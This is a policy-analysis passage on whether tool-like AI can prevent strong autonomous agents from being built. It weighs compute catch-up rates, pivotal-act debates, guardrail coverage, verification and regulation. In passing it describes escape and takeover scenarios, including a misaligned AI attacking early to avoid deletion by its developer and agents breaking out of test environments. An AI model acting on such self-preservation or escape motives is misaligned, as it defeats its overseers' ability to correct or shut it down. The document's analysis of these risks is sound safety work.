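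Theft could transfer things that companies never publish, including their newest models, training code, environments and records of failed experiments. Somebody who stole only a model's parameters would need the same other resources as somebody who downloaded an open-weight model, but wouldn't have to wait months for the model. Some tools for breaking into computers are already spreading. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 could build working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, from Firefox security fixes that were public but hadn't yet reached users. Attacking a browser is much easier than copying a frontier model out of a guarded data centre, so this is only weak evidence about theft from AI companies.

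Paid access lets customers use a research tool without owning it. Google's cloud customers can use AlphaEvolve to improve a training program if they supply the starting code and a scoring function. Google could refuse them or cut them off, which it couldn't do with a published model. But a request to make a training routine faster looks much the same whether the customer is training a tool or an agent. A customer Google refused could instead run an open-source system such as CodeEvolve with an open-weight model.

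### How fast catching up gets cheaper

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how quickly developers need less computing power to reach a given level of ability. They combined many benchmarks into one score and assumed that

*C* = *k* log *F* + *b*,

where *C* is a model's ability, *F* is the computing power for its training, *k* is how much extra computing power helps, and *b* is the quality of its algorithms. From three families of Meta's Llama models they estimated *k* at 0.168. Among the most capable models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year, so the computing power needed for a fixed ability fell each year by a factor of

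*e*^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6.

The three families gave very different values of *k*, so the plausible range is from 1 (no fall) to 50. Following the models with the best algorithms, rather than the most capable models, gave a factor of 9.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), a post from MIRI's Technical Governance Team, used a more direct method and got a much higher figure. For each level of ability, it found the least computing power any model had used to reach that level so far, and measured how fast that minimum fell. The median across the levels was a factor of 16 a year, and the weighted average was about 60. The post's overall estimate was 20, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

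The two sides disagree partly about whether to count distilled models. Ho and colleagues left them out because the computing power used to train a distilled model doesn't include what another developer used to train its teacher. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* replies that followers can learn from existing models, so an estimate of catch-up should include distilled models. MIRI has the better argument about how research capacity spreads, but its method is sensitive to a few unusual models. Ho and colleagues had tried a similar method in an appendix, found a median of about 10 and a range from 2 to 400, and called it unreliable.

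Shah, one of Ho's co-authors, thought MIRI's figure was too high because newer models may be tuned more closely to benchmarks or have seen the questions in training, and because reasoning models shift some of the computing from training to use. But he agreed that catch-up is much faster than the older estimate of 3 times a year. He and MIRI's author each forecast how much the computing power needed to match a particular DeepSeek model would fall in a year. Shah's figure implied a roughly 13-fold fall, and MIRI's a 20-fold fall.

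The remaining uncertainty still has large effects. If a training run costs $1 billion today and chip prices stay the same, the cost of matching its result would be:

| Yearly fall in computing power needed | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| 6 times | $167 million | $28 million |
| 20 times | $50 million | $2.5 million |
| 60 times | $17 million | $280,000 |

After two years, a well-funded company could afford the run in the first row, and a small group could afford the one in the last. These costs cover only the final run, and a follower also needs to run experiments. MiniMax and Z.ai (Zhipu AI) still use much more computing power on experiments than on final training runs, according to Epoch AI.

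### Adding agency to a pretrained model

A developer that already has a capable model may need little data to make it act as an agent. In *LIMI*, Xiao, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained a language model on 78 demonstrations of software and research work. It scored 73.5% on AgencyBench, a test of such work, compared with 45.1% for the best of the four rival models they list. It also did far better than models they had trained on 10,000 examples.

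The demonstrations were long, averaging 42,400 tokens, but all 78 total only about 3.3 million. Sixty of the requests came from the work of developers and researchers, and GPT-5 wrote the other 18 from real code changes. One request is to build a five-in-a-row board game in five stages, ending with a computer opponent that searches several moves ahead.

Some pretrained models can act as agents without further training. *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (Oh, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested pretrained models using a simple prompt and software that tolerated badly formatted tool calls. On WebShop, a simulated shopping task, Google's Gemma 4 model with 31 billion parameters solved more than 85% of the tasks at least once in 128 attempts. The version that Google had trained further solved 56%, but was much more likely to succeed on any single attempt.

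However, pretraining may already include examples of agent-like behaviour. *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training* (2026) describes a 30-billion-parameter model whose developers added records of such behaviour in the last three of five pretraining stages. Oh and colleagues tested models whose developers haven't fully disclosed their training methods, so some of the agentic ability that seemed to emerge without dedicated training may have come from similar data.

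Other research suggests that further training remains important. *Scaling Agents via Continual Pre-training* (2025) found that the same agent-trained base model performed very differently depending on the examples used to train it further. The survey *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) cites evidence that long reinforcement learning can produce solutions a pretrained model doesn't find even in many attempts, which conflicts with the pattern Oh and colleagues saw. That training is expensive, but its cost is falling. *PivotRL* (2026) reports competitive results on coding tasks with a quarter as many practice steps, by concentrating on the moments when a model's choice matters most.

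These results show that weak agency can require few resources. They don't carry over easily to strong agency, because the tasks are bounded. Xiao and colleagues include discovering problems in their definition of agency, but each of their demonstrations starts with a user's request that also sets the conditions for success. A strong agent would have to keep pursuing a goal after completing such a request.

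It would also have to be reliable. Succeeding once in 128 attempts is useful when a program can pick out the successful attempt and the failures do no harm. In a project of 100 steps, an agent that gets each step right 95% of the time finishes without an error in only 0.6% of attempts. At 99.9% per step, it does so in 90%. Agents can correct some mistakes, so the requirement is less strict than this, but it is still very different from finding one good attempt among many.

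Training on long tasks could be the largest cost. If a developer gives an agent 16 attempts at each of 1,000 tasks, and each attempt takes ten minutes, the attempts take about 111 days in total. If each attempt takes a week, they take about 307 years. The developer can run the attempts in parallel, but this requires many more chips. Strong agency would be much cheaper to develop if skills learned on short tasks carried over to projects lasting months, but none of these studies tested whether they do.

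### When one developer is enough

Suppose each developer able to build a strong agent independently has a 5% chance of doing so in a given year. With *n* such developers, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.95^*n*,

which is 14% for 3 developers and 64% for 20.

Nobody in this example has to be malicious. In 2016 Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described the *unilateralist's curse*, which arises when several people can each take an action that affects everyone. Each of them judges whether it would do more good than harm. If the action is a mistake, only one person has to overestimate its benefits for it to happen. If the 5% is each developer's chance of wrongly deciding that a strong agent would be beneficial, and then building it, adding well-meaning developers makes the mistake more likely. If three developers agreed to go ahead only when at least two were in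 favour, the chance would fall from 14% to 0.7%.

Real developers read the same research and may make the same mistakes, so their decisions aren't independent, which lowers the combined chance. If they all decided alike, it would stay at 5% however many developers there were. But a developer that expects a rival to build an agent may be more willing to build one first, which would raise every developer's chance above 5%.

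How fast capacity spreads also matters. If the number of capable developers grew from 3 to 8 to 20 over three years, the chance that somebody built a strong agent in that time would be about 80%, compared with 37% if the number stayed at 3.

### What slows the spread

Limited access to computing power probably slows this spread the most. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing power as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. American export controls limit the chips that Chinese companies can buy, though they can smuggle some, rent others through the cloud or wait for better domestic ones. Epoch AI thinks the gap is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years, but is less sure about later.

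Epoch AI asks whether these companies can compete at the frontier, but the deferral argument doesn't require them to. A developer two years behind can still build a strong agent if by then it can afford to build what the leaders could have built two years earlier. A chip shortage therefore mostly delays such developers, though the delay would be longer if strong agency required huge amounts of practice on long tasks.

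Keeping models closed also slows the spread, but companies change their minds. Meta backed away from open releases and then said it would eventually publish versions of its next models, while Baidu abandoned its commitment to closed models after DeepSeek published R1. The unilateralist's curse applies to these decisions as well. If ten companies have similar models and one releases its model, anyone can download it even if the other nine keep theirs private.

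Developers also rely on *tacit knowledge*, the practical know-how that papers leave out, such as how to recognise that a training run is going wrong. It often spreads when researchers change jobs. Epoch AI reports that junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for purchasing power. The higher pay probably helps the American companies retain their researchers and the knowledge they hold.

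Good research tools could weaken this barrier by giving inexperienced teams some of the help an expert colleague would give. But the leading developers have better tools and more chips, so Epoch AI expects that using AI for research could widen their lead over the next few years. It would then take longer before anyone else could build a strong agent, and whether one was built in the meantime would depend on whether the leaders kept to building tools.

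## Whether tool-like systems can stop strong agents from being built

As long as models, methods and chips keep spreading, more developers will become able to build a strong agent. Premise 4 of the deferral argument is that nothing, including the tools, will stop all of them. Tallinn questioned this premise on 13 June 2011, in the emails he and Karnofsky published. He asked whether teams of people aided by narrow AI could become powerful enough to delay or block general AI, for example by making an all-controlling world government possible. He thought the chance was worth considering but "significantly below 50%".

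One reason for his doubt was that a narrow AI leaves its owners open to attack in whatever it does badly. A team with an excellent weapons designer and a poor model of human behaviour could lose to rivals who were good at deceiving people.

Karnofsky replied two days later that the tool he had in mind needn't be narrow, and that a week's lead could let its owner take control of the world's resources and stop everyone else's AI projects. If he was right, premise 4 could fail, but only because one group had taken control of the world. In 2026 the leading companies were months ahead of the best open-weight models and had gained no such advantage, though their models were much weaker than the tool Karnofsky imagined.

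### An act too weak to be dangerous

Yudkowsky denied that a safe tool could do the job. His essay *AGI Ruin* (2022), which MIRI publishes on its website, argues roughly as follows:

1. AI chips are everywhere and algorithms keep improving. Two years after the leading developer is able to destroy the world, five others will be able to.
2. If the leaders all hold back, they gain time, but the danger returns unless progress in hardware and software stops everywhere.
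3. So while only a few developers have such AI, one of them has to use it for something that prevents everyone else from building an AI that causes catastrophe. This is a *pivotal act*.
4. An AI weak enough to be safe can't do anything that large. If a pivotal act were easy, people could do it now, without waiting for AI.

His example of a pivotal act is destroying all the world's GPUs, the chips that run most AI. He doesn't recommend it, and he calls it a mild overestimate of the power a pivotal act requires. He compares a harmless but useless AI to a sponge, which is very safe but does nothing to stop a rival six months later.

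The fourth step carries most of the argument. Suppose that *h* is the power of people without advanced AI, *p* is the power a pivotal act requires, and *d* is the power at which an AI becomes dangerous. A *pivotal weak act* would need

*h* < *p* < *d*.

Yudkowsky says there is no way to use tool-like systems to stop strong agents from being built. He doesn't prove this, but points out that people have looked for a way and nobody has named one. This is some evidence, though the search has been short and most of the people searching have had no access to such systems.

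A single scale of power also hides two possibilities. First, some jobs are beyond people only because they take too much labour. A reviewer who can check 2,000 lines of code a day would need 500,000 working days to check a billion lines, so 100 reviewers working 250 days a year would need 20 years. A tool no cleverer than one of these reviewers could finish in days if its owner ran enough copies. Second, Bengio and colleagues argue that danger depends on goals and affordances as well as intelligence. If so, a system could be very intelligent and still be below *d*.

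Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, gives a reason to doubt that second possibility in *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin* (2023). He expects promising pivotal acts to need new science and engineering, and thinks that any sequence of actions able to push the world into a very hard-to-reach state tends to be dangerous. It makes little difference whether an AI carries out the actions or prints them for people to follow. If people pass messages between parts of a system, or do its physical work, without understanding the consequences, they are only carrying out the system's actions for it.

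This is a good objection to asking a tool for a machine that destroys GPUs, because nobody could be sure what else the machine would do. It is much weaker against the code review, where a programmer can examine each reported flaw separately. The weak-act claim is therefore more plausible for one dramatic act than for a large amount of ordinary work. But ordinary work counts against premise 4 only if it eventually stops the people who want strong agents from building them.

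Yudkowsky also argues that developers can't let an AI fail at destroying GPUs a thousand times until it learns how, so they would have to train it on cheap, safe tasks and hope that both its ability and its good behaviour carried over to a huge, unfamiliar one. Christiano answers in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* that the first transformative systems will probably do big projects by combining skills learned on smaller tasks that give quick feedback. Many people would take part at first, and fewer as automation increased. Drexler's services would work in much the same way.

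### Whether one act has to be decisive

Christiano mainly objects to the idea of a pivotal act itself. He thinks that aligned AI can shorten the dangerous period by advancing alignment research, demonstrating the risk convincingly, and using up what he calls "free energy", the easy opportunities that an unaligned AI might otherwise exploit to grow explosively. If aligned systems have already found the profitable trades and repaired the insecure computers, a newly built agent has fewer such opportunities.

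Many small measures can together greatly reduce the risk. If the chance of a catastrophic agent in a given year is 20%, and ten independent measures each remove a fifth of the remaining risk, the chance falls to 0.2 × 0.8¹⁰, or about 2%. However, a 2% annual risk adds up to about 64% over 50 years. To refute premise 4, the measures have to keep getting stronger or last until strong agents are no longer dangerous. They may also fail together if they share a weakness, such as depending on one government.

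Even some critics of the term "pivotal act" think that defence will need powerful AI. *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* prefers the term "AI defense system", which leaves the system's form open, but holds that its AI must be aligned and highly capable. Seth Herd, in *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* (2024), fears that general AI will otherwise spread until many groups have it and whoever attacks first probably wins. He later added that the first groups to control such AI would probably attempt a pivotal act before that happened, even if it was risky.

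Christiano thinks this route is more dangerous than its supporters admit. A company that could force everyone else to give up powerful computers could also force a new political order on them, and governments would correctly see it as a threat to their existence. He expects governments to respond much more strongly than Yudkowsky expects. Persuading them to restrict AI would be an unusual success by historical standards, but he thinks it is far more likely than Yudkowsky's estimates of humanity's chances imply.

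The AI researcher Andrew Critch objects to developers even planning such an act. In *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022) he considers a company that intends to shut down its rivals by hacking them, destroying their hardware, running media campaigns against them or threatening them. He argues that it would have to hire people willing to treat the rest of the world as an enemy. Other institutions would stop cooperating with it, new staff who disagreed would arouse suspicion, and once the company had a powerful AI it would be under pressure to use it before anyone could interfere. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022) he adds that rivals would hear of the plan, fear a disastrous mistake and hurry to build a powerful AI first.

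Critch accepts that if the world lets unsafe projects continue, one of them will probably cause human extinction. He also thinks humanity should develop ways to disable AI hardware in an emergency, but he denies that AI companies should be the ones to do it. He argues that long before a company has general AI, it will have AI with surprising abilities that it can show to influential outsiders, who can then help regulate the technology.

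One reader replied that people who favour pivotal acts already understand the drawbacks but are more pessimistic about convincing institutions such as the United Nations. The reader added that "Humanity should do X" is not a plan. Another suggested that technical and political ability can partly replace each other. That seems right, and it makes a strong case for using tool-like systems to increase political ability, because evidence and verification don't require an AI that acts alone.

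### Guardrails and the agents they miss

A guardrail restrains only the agents whose owners use it. If a share *c* of agents have the guardrail, it removes a share *e* of the risk from each of them, and all agents are equally dangerous, the share of the original risk that remains is

1 − *ce*.

A guardrail that removes 99% of the risk from 90% of agents leaves 10.9% of the total risk, with 0.9 points from the agents it covers and 10 from the rest. Even if it worked perfectly on the agents it covers, 10% would remain. A weaker guardrail that removed only 90% of the risk but covered 99% of agents would also leave 10.9%.

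In practice, the uncovered agents are likely to be more dangerous, because reckless owners are less likely to install a guardrail. If the uncovered tenth of agents accounts for half of the total risk, the first guardrail leaves 50.5% of that risk in place.

Coverage therefore deserves at least as much attention as accuracy, and a research group can't provide it alone. A government could require large data centres to run an approved check on every agent they host, or insurers could refuse policies to companies without one. Either measure would reach many users who would never have installed a guardrail voluntarily, but not somebody running an open-weight model on private hardware. Because no experiments on LawZero's design have been published, its *e* is as uncertain as its *c*.

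### Hardening computers

Securing software against attack would make it harder to steal models from careful companies and would limit what an escaped agent could reach. It wouldn't stop a developer with its own model and chips from building a strong agent.

Finding and repairing software flaws is the kind of defence with the most practical evidence. In August 2025 DARPA, the American military's research agency, held the final of a contest for systems that do this in widely used software without human help. The finalists' systems found 54 of the flaws the organisers had planted and repaired 43 of them. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. The agents that tested OpenAI's research environments during its September 2026 pause did similar work. All these systems had bounded tasks, so weak agency was enough.

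Suppose a program has 100 serious flaws and its owners find and repair 95. If attackers have a 50% chance of finding each of the other five, the chance that they find at least one is 1 − 0.5⁵, or 97%. The 50% figure assumes that the attackers' tools can detect flaws that the owners' tools miss. If both sides use similar tools, the attackers will mostly miss the same five, so owners who search first have a real advantage.

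Defenders keep their advantage only if users install patches quickly, because a published patch can also guide attackers, as it did in GLM-5.3's attacks on Firefox. Finding flaws faster may make this problem worse for hospitals and power companies, which can't restart their machines every time a supplier publishes a patch.

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, was pessimistic about defence in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* (2022). He argued that destroying things is often easier than protecting them, that an out-of-control AI can break laws its opponents obey, and that people may not trust friendly AI systems with the powers an adequate defence would require. A defence made only of tools avoids part of the trust problem, since people keep those powers themselves, but it responds more slowly.

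However, the first attackers may be fairly weak. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* (2025) argues that a misaligned AI might attack before it had a good chance of winning. If it expects its developer to replace it within months, it may prefer a small chance of success to certain deletion. It might also overestimate its own strength. Hardened computers would be most useful against weak attackers, and a failed attack would give governments evidence of the danger while they could still act on it.

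### Checking what other countries train

States are unlikely to accept limits on training unless they can check that others keep to them. In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check. The chips used for training would occasionally save a fingerprint of the model, and the developer would keep records of the training run. Inspectors could then repeat small parts of the run to see whether the records produce a model that matches the fingerprints.

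Inspectors wouldn't have to repeat everything. If a share *f* of the records is false and they check *k* parts at random, the chance of catching at least one false part is

1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*.

With 5% of the records false, checking 60 parts is enough for a 95% chance.

Tool-like AI could make such inspections more acceptable. A developer won't want a foreign inspector to read its training code, but both countries might agree to use a model that reads the code, reports only whether the training run broke the rules, and is then erased. They would first have to make sure the model hadn't been built to give false answers, which is difficult when either country could gain a lot from a hidden flaw.

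METR's 2026 review of Anthropic is the nearest thing to a trial of close inspection described so far. People carried it out, with the company's consent. A country inspecting a rival could expect less cooperation.

The method would miss chips that a country never declares and small training runs like LIMI's, which can be enough to add weak agency. Strong agency may be easier to detect if developers can obtain it only by having a model practise projects that last for weeks, because they would need enough chips to run thousands of long attempts at once. If the skills carry over from short tasks, developers won't need that many chips, and a limit on strong agents would be much harder to verify than a limit on model size.

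### Forecasts that persuade

Critch's plan depends on convincing people outside the companies, and better forecasts might help. Yudkowsky ridicules a version of this idea in *AGI Ruin*. He imagines developers releasing GPT-4 on Twitter to give scientifically literate arguments about everything, which he thinks would be "cool" but wouldn't stop a rival laboratory from destroying the world. He is right that arguments alone stop nobody, but a government that believed them could stop such a laboratory with export controls, inspections and criminal law.

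AI forecasters were already fairly good by 2025. That October, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that the best human forecasters still beat every language model on its ForecastBench test, but that the models would match them around the end of 2026 if current trends continued. Most of the test's questions are about events that happen often enough for people to learn from past examples.

A government can't check a forecast of catastrophe in this way. Suppose one forecaster puts the risk at 10% a year and another at 1%. Five years without a catastrophe would favour the second forecaster only slightly, because the first gave that outcome a 59% chance and the second gave it 95%. The government would have to judge the forecasters by their records on other questions, which may be a poor guide to their accuracy about an unprecedented event.

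Forecasts of smaller steps would be more useful. A tool could predict that models will be able to break out of a certain kind of test environment within six months, and officials could then check whether it was right. It would need to be right several times before they had much reason to trust its warning about the next step. So far, incidents seem to have prompted governments to act more than predictions have. The agreements of autumn 2026, for example, followed an attack.

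### Allowing tools and restricting agents

Governments could also write the distinction between tools and agents into law. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, proposes something close to this in *Keep The Future Human* (2025). He expects the present course to end in a loss of control, perhaps after a world war. He would permit AI with one or two of the properties of high intelligence, generality and autonomy, but ban systems that combine all three. A program that predicts protein structures would be legal because it is narrow, and a question-answering system would be legal because it isn't autonomous.

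He suggests two main ways to enforce this. Developers of systems that combine all three properties would be strictly liable for the harm they cause, meaning victims wouldn't have to prove negligence. Computing power would also be capped at about 10²⁷ operations for training a model and 10²⁰ operations a second for running it.

Computing power is easier to measure than autonomy, but a cap on it becomes weaker as algorithms improve. If the computing power needed for a given ability falls sixfold each year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, after two years a developer at the cap could match a system that would take 36 times the cap today. If it falls 20-fold each year, as MIRI's researchers estimated, the figure is 400 times. Regulators would have to keep lowering the cap. It would also restrict large tools as well as large agents, so many companies and scientists who would happily give up strong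 agents would oppose it.

Liability applies more directly to agency, but a company could legally sell a tool and leave its customers to add the loop that turns it into an agent. The law would have to cover whoever assembles the system as well as whoever trains the model. Liability would also do little to deter a government, or a developer who expected to be beyond any court's reach if the project succeeded.

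A lasting restriction would refute premise 4 even if it came in stages. In *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions* (2021), Yudkowsky was less worried about the leading companies than about later ones, once the technology had spread further. He guessed that some leaders at DeepMind and Anthropic would rather coordinate than destroy the world, and thought they should coordinate even if this gained only a year.

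The rules in force in 2026 were much weaker than Aguirre's. The European Union's AI Act and California's 2025 law on frontier AI impose duties such as assessing risks and reporting serious incidents on developers of very large models. Both laws identify these models mainly by the computing power used in training, and neither prohibits strong agents. The White House accord with the leading companies was voluntary. The waiting period that Amodei wanted in law was still a proposal, and it would apply to tools and agents alike.

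The United States and China agreed on a hotline for reporting AI incidents. The hotline might stop one government from mistaking an escaped agent for a deliberate attack by the other, but it doesn't limit what either country trains. An agreement to restrict strong agents would need a definition of them that both sides accept and a way to check compliance.
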